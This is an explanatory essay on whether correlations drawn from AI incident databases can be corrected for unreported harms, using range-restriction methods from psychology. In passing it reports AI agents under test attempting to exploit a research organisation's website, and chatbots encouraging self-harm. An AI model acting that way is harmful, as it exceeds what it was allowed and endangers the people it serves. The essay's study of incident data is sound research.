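# Can correlations drawn from voluntarily reported AI incidents be corrected for what goes unreported?

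## What does an AI incident database record, and which correlations can be computed from it?

AI incident databases are public collections of reports about events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Entries include fatal car crashes, wrongful arrests, invented court citations and faked videos of politicians. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) traces the idea to aviation, where shared accident records helped the industry stop repeating the same failures. US law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents, but the few laws that require AI developers to report anything cover only narrow classes of event. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* accordingly describes its holdings as representative of "public incidents", those that the popular or research press had covered, rather than of everything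 that went wrong.

Researchers would like to use AI incident databases to learn whether some measured feature of an AI model, a *model property* (written $x$), is correlated with more harm or with worse harm. The property might be a score on a capability test, a result on a safety test, or whether the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. But the databases hold only harms that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and reported. Statisticians have methods for correcting correlations computed from unrepresentative samples. Whether any of them can work here depends on what a record contains.

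### Two databases built from news

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors check each submission and group those about the same event under one incident number. Most submissions are news stories, but some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on an article they have read rather than searching for incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024 and found that four named people accounted for about half.

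Because so few people do this work, one editor's interests can affect the statistics. Atherton (2026), who edits the AIID, gives an example in *AI Incident Roundup*. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and then work backward in time. As a result, about fifteen of the 148 incident numbers that the database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

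The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to collect entries for the other large database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Two language models sort the clusters that touch on AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model then uses three articles per event to write a title and summary and fill in fields such as harm type, severity and country. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), relies on public submissions and human review, as the AIID does, but includes controversies as well as incidents.

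The AIID and AIM also define incidents differently. The AIID accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played some part, and contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. AIM counts an event as an incident only if it resulted in injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It records events that could plausibly lead to such harm as *hazards*.

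Around May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). Both have grown since. The AIID's incident numbers had passed 1,800 by mid-November, and AIM's front page showed about 19,565 entries in early December.

None of these totals is a count of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. AIM returned 77 full matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the danger. Some of the duplicates arise because AIM's pipeline attaches articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or a long feature months later can appear as a new incident. The AIID undercounted harms. Its 12 matches for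 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two entries: an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote self-harm and other damage.

### How a harm becomes a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six stages. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must attribute it to AI. A record of it must be created and survive. The record must reach a person who discloses it, the database must capture that report, and the event must fall within the database's scope. Together, these stages make up the *reporting filter*.

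A small accident in Japan shows how a harm reaches the database. On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, on the first day of a trial service, swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Passengers were on board, so the collision was detected immediately, and it was easy to attribute because the bus was driving itself. The city recorded the time, place and circumstances and disclosed them in a notice on its website. Somebody captured the notice, and the AI Incident Database lists the collision as Incident 1825. Nobody was hurt, but the collision qualified because the database accepts near harms and harm to property.

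For contrast, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises everyone from certain postcodes. Rejected applicants see only the rejection, so detection is doubtful. Those who do suspect unfairness may well blame the bank's staff or policy before they think of a model. The evidence is spread across thousands of loan files that nobody has compared. No single applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist takes up the story. Even if a local paper did, databases whose sources are heavily weighted towards English might miss the article. The case would easily meet the definition of an incident, but nobody ever assesses it against that definition. The harm is probably far greater than in the bus case, yet the lender eventually replaces the model and no public record of the harm exists.

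The chance that a harm which occurred ends up in the database is its *reporting probability*, $\pi$. It is the product of the chances at the six stages, each taken among the harms that survived the stages before:

$$\pi = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

Because the chances multiply, moderate differences at each stage produce large differences in how often harms are recorded. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages enters the database slightly more than half the time, while one with a 50% chance at each stage enters once in 64 times.

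Harms are most likely to be reported when they are sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI. They are also more likely to be reported when they involve consumer products or regulated sectors and affect individuals, especially English speakers with the means to make themselves heard. Typical examples are a chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media and a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Algorithmic bias revealed by a lawsuit falls somewhere in the middle. Slow, subtle and diffuse harms are rarely recorded, especially where the victims are poor or remote and the people who know about the harm have reasons to keep quiet. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) adds that defining an incident as a single event excludes damage that builds up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking.

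Companies rarely report AI incidents in their securities filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,901 incidents against the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them.

### Correlation in a selected sample

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together across a set of cases. The usual coefficient, $r$, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when cases with a high $x$ tend to have a high $y$, negative when they tend to have a low one, and near zero when the two show no straight-line relation. Writing $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages,

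$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator adds up one term per case, which is positive when $x$ and $y$ are on the same side of their averages and negative when they are on opposite sides. It is divided by a measure of how much $x$ and $y$ each vary, so the result doesn't depend on their units.

*Selection* means that the recorded cases are not a random sample of the cases one wants to know about. It can weaken, reverse or create a correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a famous chatbot and an obscure one each cause 100 harms, 20 of them grave. Journalists report half of the famous chatbot's harms, both grave and minor. They also report half of the obscure chatbot's grave harms, but only one in eight of its minor ones, because minor harms from an unknown product are less newsworthy. The database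 then holds 50 records for the famous chatbot and 20 for the obscure one, with 10 grave harms each. Half of the obscure chatbot's records are grave, compared with a fifth of the famous one's, even though the two chatbots are equally dangerous.

How far a statistician can correct for selection depends on what is still known about the cases that were not selected. A developer might keep a log of a million conversations, with the date, length and model version of each, and pay reviewers to check some of them for harm. The log is then a *censored sample*, because the unchecked conversations are still listed but their outcomes are missing. An analyst can compare the checked and unchecked conversations, estimate how the chance of a check depends on length or version, and use that estimate to attempt a correction.

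A *truncated sample* contains no data on the cases that weren't selected, not even a count of them. An incident database is a truncated sample of harms. No column in it refers to the borrowers the credit model turned down, and its records don't show how many other harms there were or which models they involved.

### What varies from record to record

Most people would first want to use an incident database to find out whether harm is more likely with some models than with others. Let $y$ be 1 where an AI system did harm and 0 where it did not. Every record in the database has $y = 1$, so the average is 1, every difference $y_i - \bar{y}$ is 0, and the formula for the correlation coefficient $r$ gives zero divided by zero. The correlation between harm and any other variable, including the model used, is therefore undefined rather than zero, and adding more records of harm would not change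 that.

Near harms and AIM's hazards cannot stand in for the missing zeros, because they are not ordinary uses of AI that ended well. The hazards that the OECD monitor listed for 2 December 2026 include a Swiss regulator's warning about cyberattacks and Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity, which the software had filed under the harm type "Physical (death)". Comparing incidents with entries like these would show something about what journalists write. A study of harm needs records of the conversations and car journeys in which nothing happened, and no incident database collects those.

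Researchers can still use the records to calculate three correlations between a model property and harm, though each addresses a narrower question than the one above.

The *occurrence correlation* is the link across models between a property and how often harm occurs. To get at it, an analyst stops treating the single record as the unit and counts records per model. One could take thirty chatbots, count the AIID records for each, and set the counts against the chatbots' scores on a safety test. A chatbot with no records can enter with a zero, provided that the list of chatbots comes from somewhere other than the database. That rescues the list of models from truncation, but it does nothing for the counts themselves, because a count, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, mixes three quantities. If $E$ is the *exposure*, the amount of use in which harm could occur, and $h$ is the *harm rate*,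 the number of harms per unit of exposure, then with one record per reported harm

$$\text{expected records} = E \times h \times \pi$$

In May 2024, the AIID held 39 incidents with Tesla as the deployer and 12 with Cruise, a robotaxi company, according to Agarwal and Nene's tally. These counts don't show that Cruise was safer, because its fleet was far smaller. Cruise had 950 vehicles when it recalled its whole fleet's software after an accident in October 2023, while Tesla had sold millions of cars.

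The *severity correlation* is the correlation, across harms, between a model property and how bad the harm is. Among records of chatbots that gave dangerous medical advice, for example, it would show whether higher capability scores go with graver injuries. It can be computed because severity varies between records, and its definition doesn't include exposure because it covers only harms that have already happened. But severity is hard to measure. Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge from the records in either the AIID or AIAAIC. AIM has a severity field, but a language model fills it in from three news articles. Reports also often stop before the outcome is known. In those cases Li and colleagues coded the worst that could have happened. When a chatbot had persuaded a user to put down a dog, for example, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered for it. That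 rule is reasonable for building a taxonomy, but a severity score based on it is partly a guess.

The *type association* is the link between a model property and the kind of harm, given that harm occurred. For example, an analyst might take all records about image generators and check whether sexual imagery accounts for a larger share of the records on open-weight models than of those on models that run only on their developers' servers. This comparison does not require knowing the total number of harms, which is much of its appeal.

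Computing correlations requires categories that people apply consistently, which the databases only partly provide. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that none has been applied across the full database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that 214 of more than 750 incidents had labels from the main scheme for classifying harms. Researchers can code the records themselves, but with middling reliability. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agreement between coders on harm categories was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the customary threshold for firm conclusions.

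### Which model was it?

All three links require a value of $x$ for each record. Looking up a model's capability score or safety-test result requires knowing which model was involved, and this is often unknown. Agarwal and Nene compared the data fields of the AIID and AIAAIC and found that both named a developer and a deployer, AIAAIC also named the system, and neither had a field for the model version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases also lack system details, activity logs and information about the tools available to an AI agent.

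The titles in Atherton's roundup give a rough idea of how specific the records are. Of the 122 titles from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592, ten mention ChatGPT and only one includes a language model's version, GPT-4o. The articles behind the titles sometimes contain more detail, but anyone who wanted versions for a whole database would have to search the articles one by one and would often find nothing.

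"ChatGPT" is the name of a product, and OpenAI has repeatedly changed the model behind it. Mengesha and colleagues used the company's published figures to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave an undesirable answer in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They put the share at about 60% until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and about 8% from October to the end of the year. A record marked only "ChatGPT, 2025" could therefore belong to models whose estimated failure rates differ more than sevenfold. An exact date narrows down which model was involved, but users could also choose a model other than the default, and some of these conversations lasted months.

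Sometimes the model can't be identified. Victims of a deepfake scam see the video but not the software that made it, and the AI Incident Database keeps a separate page for incidents involving unknown generative AI tools, including a faked endorsement by Guernsey's chief minister. In other cases, the people who report an incident deliberately leave out the model's name. In October 2026, AI agents being tested by a safety firm attempted to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation (Incident 1828). Epoch's public account named neither the models nor their developers because Epoch had not verified which ones were involved, so the incident has no value for $x$.

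Researchers tend to link incidents to companies because this is easier than linking them to models. Allmendinger and colleagues merged records from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents and linked each, where they could, to the organisation that had provided or deployed the system. They did not trace the general-purpose model that another firm might have supplied for the product. Company links are good enough for a study of corporate disclosure, but a study of model properties requires links to specific models, since one company may offer a dozen with very different scores.

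### What published analyses do with the records

Most published work counts incidents. Booth (2026) reported in TIME, using AIID figures, that AI-related incidents had risen 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. According to the OECD's monitor (AIM), incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both statements can be true, but neither measures harms per use, because the first has no denominator and the second divides by the amount of AI news. The data better support the approach in the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage.

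Academic studies add co-occurrence tables, which show how often two labels appear in the same incident. Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents involving generative AI by the harm, the people it affected and the failure that led to it. They left AIM out because software curates it and because it defines an incident more broadly. They found that most reported incidents result from problems of use rather than technical faults, and that the harm mostly falls on people other than the user. They write that their data probably do not represent the scope or frequency of real-world harms.

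Jiao and colleagues did the same for 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM. Their tables contain something close in form to a type association. Psychological harm to a child occurred in 49 of the 146 incidents (34%) where the main failure was a design that invited overreliance or posed as a human companion, compared with 117 of the 398 (29%) where it was a breach of what people expect in a given setting. However, coders judged both variables from the same news reports, and neither variable is a property of a model. The coding scheme has no column for benchmark scores or even model names. Jiao and colleagues fitted no statistical models and tested no hypotheses. They define "prevalence" as frequency within their own collection. They caution that the predominance of sexualised imagery in it reflects what surfaces in public reporting, while a child's slowly growing dependence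 on a chatbot seldom produces an event that anyone would report.

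## How do range-restriction corrections recover a correlation, and do they fit incident data?

Psychologists worked with selected samples long before anyone collected reports of AI harm. A graduate school wants to know how well an entrance test predicts grades among all applicants, but it only has grades for the students it admits. Employers have the same problem with hiring tests, because they never see how the rejected applicants would have performed.

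*Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) uses the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for graduate admission, as an example. Admitted students typically score higher than applicants as a whole, and their scores are less spread out (they have a smaller standard deviation). This narrower spread is called *range restriction*, and it usually makes the test look like a poorer predictor than it is. In 1903 the statistician Karl Pearson published formulas that estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted, and psychologists have used versions of them ever since.

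An incident database is in some ways like a class of admitted students, since both include only cases that passed a selection process. Whether Pearson's formulas apply to incident data depends on what determines which incidents get reported, and on how much an analyst can find out about the unreported ones.

### Why the correlation shrinks and the slope does not

Suppose a school admits every applicant who scores above a cut-off on a test ($x$) and nobody below it. At each score above the cut-off, the average grade ($y$) is the same as it would have been if the school had admitted everyone, because no applicant with that score was turned away. If the relation between $x$ and $y$ is a straight line, the line for admitted students therefore has the same *slope* (the average change in $y$ for each extra point of $x$) as the line for all applicants, but covers a shorter range of scores.

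The correlation behaves differently because it depends on how much of the variation in $y$ $x$ accounts for. Test scores vary less among admitted students than among applicants, while motivation, health and luck cause as much variation in grades in one group as in the other. Test scores therefore account for a smaller share of the variation in grades among admitted students.

Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, show the effect with 5,000 simulated people and a true correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the people in the top half on $x$ did not move the regression line but lowered the correlation to 0.398.

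Range restriction can also put two predictors in the wrong order. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, one test has a true correlation of 0.50 with performance and a second has 0.45. If an employer selects the top 30% on the better test, the correlations among the people hired fall to 0.29 and 0.33, respectively. The better test now looks worse because selection narrowed its range more.

### The formula for direct selection

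When selection depends only on $x$, the correction follows from the unchanged slope. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of $x$ in the selected sample divided by its standard deviation in the population. A $u$ of 1 means no restriction, and smaller values mean more restriction. Let $\rho$ be the correlation in the population and $r$ the correlation in the selected sample.

In the population, $\rho$ equals the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of $x$ and divided by that of $y$. A share $\rho^2$ of the variance in $y$ (the square of its standard deviation) goes with $x$, and the remaining $1-\rho^2$ does not. Selection on $x$ multiplies the $x$-related part by $u^2$ and leaves the rest alone, so the variance of $y$ falls to $1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2$ of its former size. Since the slope is the same and the spread of $x$ has shrunk by the factor $u$,

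$$r = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2}}$$

Solving for $\rho$ gives the correction:

$$\rho = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2/u^2}}$$

Psychologists call this formula *Case II*, from the numbering in a 1949 textbook by Robert L. Thorndike.

Admitting the top half of applicants gives a $u$ of about 0.60. If the true correlation is 0.50, the first formula gives $0.30/\sqrt{0.84}$, or 0.33. Putting 0.33 and the same $u$ into the second formula recovers 0.50.

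If the analyst has the wrong figure for the spread among applicants and uses a $u$ of 0.40, the formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.65. With a $u$ of 0.80, it gives 0.40. The analyst could not detect either mistake from the admitted students' records, because the spread among applicants has to come from another source.

Even with the right $u$, the correction magnifies chance error along with the correlation. Dunbar and Linn calculate this effect for a sample of 100 and a corrected correlation of 0.50. If the population's spread is twice the sample's, the corrected correlation's standard error is nearly 50% larger than the uncorrected one's. The analyst would need about 117 more people to make up the lost precision, or about 328 more if the population's spread is three times the sample's.

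### When something other than x does the selecting

Most schools consider earlier grades, letters and interviews as well as a test score, so the score is only correlated with whatever decided admission. Selection on some other variable $z$ restricts $x$ *indirectly* and changes the slope as well as the correlation.

Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, explains why comparing admitted students with low and high scores does not isolate the effect of the test. A student admitted despite a low score probably has some other strength, while a student with a high score may have been admitted despite a weakness elsewhere. In Small's simulation, students' performance depended on two traits, and programmes admitted about 23% of them under various rules. Among admitted students, the correlation between a trait and performance depended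 as much on the admission rule as on the trait's real effect, and it could even turn negative when programmes weighted the traits badly.

If $z$ has been measured, Thorndike's *Case III* applies. Let $u_z$ be the restriction ratio for $z$, and write $k = 1/u_z^2 - 1$, which is zero when there is no restriction. Then

$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy} + k\,r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{1+k\,r_{xz}^2}\,\sqrt{1+k\,r_{yz}^2}}$$

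Dunbar and Linn compare Case III to a partial correlation run backwards. A partial correlation removes the variation that $x$ and $y$ share with $z$, and Case III puts back the part that selection took away. In their simulation, $z$ correlated 0.90 with $x$ and 0.60 with $y$. Keeping only the cases in the top half on $z$ reduced the correlation between $x$ and $y$ from 0.60 to 0.414. Case III raised it to 0.590. Case II, which treats $x$ as the selecting variable, raised it only to 0.540, even though $x$ and $z$ were closely related.

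Case III requires the spread of $z$ in the whole population and its correlations with $x$ and $y$ in the selected sample. Hunter and colleagues say that researchers rarely have this information. For example, interviewers usually don't record their impressions of candidates as numbers.

They offer a method for that situation, now known as *Case IV*. It assumes that the employer forms some overall judgement of each applicant's suitability, which nobody has recorded, and hires from the top down. Because the employer never saw the test being studied, its random measurement errors played no part in hiring. Selection narrowed the spread of the ability behind the scores but left the errors as they were. The observed scores therefore make the restriction look milder than it was. If $R$ is the test's reliability among applicants (the share of score variance that isn't measurement error), the restriction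 ratio for the underlying ability is

$$u_T = \sqrt{\frac{u_x^2-(1-R)}{R}}$$

Hunter and colleagues applied this to 425 studies of a US government aptitude test. The average $u_x$ was 0.67 and the reliability was 0.81, which gives a $u_T$ of 0.56. They concluded that earlier work had underestimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

Correcting the correlation without knowing $z$ requires the strong assumption that the employer's judgement is related to later performance only through the ability that the test measures. The assumption fails if interviewers also noticed diligence and diligence improves performance. Hunter and colleagues expect the correction to be too small in that case. *Revisiting Case IV*, a later paper in the *British Journal of Mathematical and Statistical Psychology*, objects that nobody can test the assumption, because the selecting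 variable is unobserved, and that earlier simulations missed the full extent of the bias.

At the other extreme, an organisation may have records of everything it selected on. Derrick Lawley extended Pearson's formulas in the 1940s to any number of selecting variables. Put the selecting variables in a group $z$ and all the others, including $y$, in a group $w$. With $S$ for tables of variances and covariances in the selected sample, and $\Sigma$ for the same tables in the population, the *Pearson–Lawley* correction is

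$$\Sigma_{ww} = S_{ww} + S_{wz}S_{zz}^{-1}(\Sigma_{zz}-S_{zz})S_{zz}^{-1}S_{zw}$$

The bracket measures how far selection changed the selecting variables, and the terms around it convert that change into changes in the other variables. If selection changed nothing, the bracket is zero and the sample's figures need no correction. Armed forces can use this correction because they test all their recruits and keep the scores. Hunter and colleagues note that such complete information is rare elsewhere.

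### What the corrections assume

All of these formulas extrapolate from observed cases to unobserved ones. The relation must therefore be a straight line across the whole population, including the part that selection removed, and the scatter of $y$ around that line must be the same everywhere.

Tests of ability often break both conditions. When a sample contains only high scorers, the corrected correlation is too low if the line flattens at high scores and too high if the scatter shrinks there. Dunbar and Linn report simulations of these errors that Dunbar ran in 1982. Case III was accurate to within about 0.01 on average when both conditions held. Its estimate was about 0.12 too low when the line flattened at the extremes and only the top 10% were selected, and about 0.04 too high when the scatter shrank instead. These differences are on the transformed scale that statisticians use to average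 correlations. Case II, applied without knowledge of the real selecting variable, gave too low a correlation in every condition.

A test on real data gave similar results. Another researcher took seven Navy training schools that had results for every student who completed the course, deleted the lower scorers, and tried to recover the full correlations. The corrected correlations were generally closer to the full ones than the uncorrected correlations were, and corrections that used several selecting variables came closest, but overcorrections were common.

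Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, are more hostile to the corrections. They argue that researchers seldom check the assumptions, and that the corrections make the tests look more predictive than they are. In one set of GRE results, a correction doubled a correlation from 0.25 to 0.50. They would rather schools gave the test to a random sample of applicants and admitted all of them, whatever their scores. After a year the school would have grades for the complete sample, so the correlation would need no correction.

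The population's spread has to be known too, and the worked example above showed what a wrong value does. The last assumption is that a case's chance of selection doesn't depend on its outcome once the selecting variables are taken into account. A school can satisfy this because it chooses students before they have any graduate grades. Econometricians developed other methods for selection that is tied to the outcome through unmeasured causes, and James Heckman's is the best known.

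### The dispute over overcorrection

Psychologists have had a century to practise with these formulas, and they still disagree sharply about the results. The disagreement is mostly about $u$.

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of how well different hiring methods predict job performance. It drew on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Most of the pooled studies didn't report the spread of scores among applicants, so the meta-analysts used the average $u$ from the few that did to correct all the others.

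Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this practice had inflated the field's main findings. The studies that report $u$ tend to have tested applicants, some of whom the employer then hired on the basis of the test. About 80% of studies instead test current employees, who were hired by some other route, so any restriction on the new test is indirect.

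Indirect restriction is usually mild. If the original selection method correlates 0.50 with the new test and the employer hired 30% of applicants, $u$ is still about 0.90. Sackett and colleagues found no pair of common hiring methods with a correlation much above 0.50. They concluded that meta-analysts had been applying large corrections to studies that needed small ones.

One example is a European meta-analysis of 120 studies on mental ability tests. Twenty of the studies supplied a restriction ratio, averaging about 0.62. Researchers had inferred about half of those ratios from the share of applicants hired, which assumes that the test alone determined who was hired. Correcting for range restriction and unreliable performance ratings raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees rather than applicants.

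Inferring $u$ from the share of applicants who receive offers can be misleading. In data from 174 American colleges, which made offers to 62% of applicants on average, $u$ was about 0.83. It would have been about 0.65 if the colleges had relied only on the SAT, an undergraduate admission test.

Sackett and colleagues also doubt the $u$ of 0.67 that Hunter and colleagues used for the government aptitude test. They calculate that indirect selection could produce that value only if nearly every employer had already hired on a very similar test and had been extremely selective. A later set of 264 studies of the same test gave 0.94. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they saw no sound basis for a value of $u$, because they preferred a slight underestimate to a large overestimate.

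*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new figures side by side. Some of the changes come from newer data as well as different corrections.

| Hiring method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 summary | Revised by Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
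| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) soon defended correction in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, replying that missing information about restriction doesn't show that there was none. Leaving a correlation uncorrected amounts to setting $u$ at 1, which is also a guess. They cite average values of $u$ of around 0.70 for mental ability tests and 0.90 for personality tests, so it seems wrong to them to apply one rule to all tests. They also describe a common situation in which indirect restriction can be severe. If an employer hired on the sum of two equally weighted measures, and the study concerns one of them, the correlation between the sum and that measure is at least 0.71 even when the two measures are unrelated. Hiring 30% of applicants would then lower $u$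 to about 0.80.

When the spread of applicants' scores is missing, Oh and colleagues would estimate it from national figures for job applicants, reduced by roughly 10% because applicants for any one job are more alike than applicants in general. A companion article, *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023), argues that high correlations between old and new selection methods are plausible, and that it is not unusual for employers to hire 30% of applicants or fewer.

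The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) endorse correction whenever the necessary information is available. They accept that severe restriction can occur in the settings their critics describe, but think those settings are uncommon.

Later evidence has mostly favoured smaller corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, examined 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for a given occupation had become more alike over time, which they attribute to rising education. National figures therefore overstate the spread among recent applicants. Using occupational figures instead, they found that corrections were now minimal in about 75% of cases. Fine (2025), in *Does concurrent validity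 really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing*, had data on unrestricted applicant groups, which are rarely available. At two large financial institutions, the same test predicted the same outcomes about equally well among employees and applicants, so correcting the employees' figures would probably have overestimated the correlation among applicants.

Sackett and colleagues seem right that a ratio from one kind of study should not be applied to another without evidence. Their critics are right that a ratio of 1 is no more neutral than any other value. Neither side disputes the formulas. The best-known correlation in personnel psychology fell from 0.51 to 0.31 largely because researchers changed their minds about how much some applicants they had not observed varied. An analyst of AI incidents would have far less evidence than those researchers had.

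### A case where the correction could work

The method fits best when each data point is a model and someone has counted all the harm for some models but not for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health ministry licenses only medical chatbots that score above a threshold on a safety test. Twelve qualify, and the ministry has reviewers check all their conversations, so it knows each chatbot's harm rate, $h$. Another 68 chatbots are on sale elsewhere, and nobody has counted the harm they do.

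This is direct selection on $x$, because the ministry chose the twelve by their test scores before it knew anything about their harm rates. The other 68 are absent from the harm data, but anyone can run the safety test on them, so the spread of $x$ across all 80 can be measured. If the standard deviation is 5 points among the twelve and 10 points among the 80, $u$ is 0.50. The correction would then turn a correlation of −0.30 between safety score and harm rate among the twelve into an estimate of −0.53 for the whole market.

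The same approach works for a yes-or-no property such as open weights. If a share $p$ of models has the property, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which can be calculated from just a list of models. Curvature is also no longer a concern, because the property has only two values and a straight line fits any two points.

The medical example is a favourable case, but twelve chatbots are too few to show whether higher scores go with less harm or more. A conventional 95% interval around the correlation of −0.30 runs from about −0.75 to 0.33, and correction widens it to about −0.91 to 0.57.

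The choice of population also matters, as it did for Steel and Fariborzi. The reference group could be the 80 chatbots on the market, or it could also include withdrawn products and hobbyists' models that hardly anyone uses. If the standard deviation in that larger group were 15 points, the same twelve chatbots would yield a corrected correlation of −0.69. Both figures could be right, because they describe different populations, so an analyst has to say which population the question is about.

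The shape of the relation can also bias the correction. A harm rate can't fall below zero, so the rates of very safe chatbots may bunch together near zero. The line would flatten there, making the correction too small, but the scatter would also shrink, making it too large. In Dunbar's simulations, the flattening usually had the larger effect. Whether it would here depends on the 68 chatbots that the ministry didn't study.

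The example depends most on how the ministry chose which chatbots to investigate. If it had investigated twelve because patients had complained about them, it would have selected on harm, and knowing all 80 safety scores would not correct for that.

### Why an incident database is different

Reported incident data lack complete counts like the ministry's. Range-restriction formulas are for samples in which the outcome is missing for some cases and correct for the rest. In incident data, every model's count is too low, by an amount that differs from model to model. An analyst estimating the occurrence correlation can list every chatbot with its safety score, which leaves no range restriction ($u = 1$). The formula would then return the correlation in the reported data unchanged, including all the distortion from uneven reporting.

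For the severity correlation, the unit is a single harm, so unreported harms are missing cases. Calculating $u$ therefore requires the spread of the model property across all harms, reported or not. This differs from its spread across models because heavily used or dangerous models account for more of the harms. Suppose half of all models have open weights, but closed models cause nine in ten harms because they are more widely used. The standard deviation of the property is then 0.50 across models and 0.30 across harms. A list of models is enough to calculate the 0.50, but calculating the 0.30 requires knowing how many harms each kind of model caused, which is the information the reporting filter removed.

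The database might not have a restricted range. If journalists were especially interested in open-weight models, so that a third of the recorded harms involved them, the standard deviation among the records would be 0.47. That would make $u$ about 1.6, and a proper correction would *reduce* the correlation.

Uneven reporting would do little damage if it were selection on $x$ alone, which leaves the slope of severity on $x$ intact. In the earlier example of a famous and an obscure chatbot, a fifth of each one's harms were grave. Suppose journalists had reported half of the famous chatbot's harms and an eighth of the obscure one's, regardless of severity. On average, a fifth of the records for each chatbot would still be grave, and an analyst could report the slope without a correction.

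But journalists, regulators, courts and the people who submit reports do pay attention to how bad a harm is, so incidents are selected partly on the outcome. Case II corrects poorly for this, as Dunbar and Linn's simulation illustrates. When they kept the half of their 5,000 people with the highest $y$, instead of the highest $x$, the regression line became flatter and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.412. This selection narrows the spread of $x$ only slightly, to about 0.88 of its full width, so Case II would raise the correlation only to about 0.46 and leave most of the bias in place.

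Swapping the roles of $x$ and $y$ in the formula would recover the full 0.60, since $y$ is now the selecting variable. To apply this to incidents, an analyst would need the standard deviation of severity among all harms, including unreported ones.

The more elaborate corrections have the same problem. For Case III, $z$ would be something like newsworthiness, a mixture of severity, novelty, the fame of the product and the victim's ability to attract attention. A researcher could score recorded incidents for newsworthiness, but not unrecorded harms. Pearson–Lawley would allow severity, fame and novelty to enter as separate variables, but it would require their variances and covariances across every harm that occurred.

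Case IV is the only one designed for a selecting variable that wasn't recorded. Using it here requires assuming that newsworthiness is related to severity only through the model property being studied. For example, among harms caused by models with the same safety score, a death would have to be no more newsworthy than a bruise.

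## How do selection models correct for missing outcomes, and what do they need?

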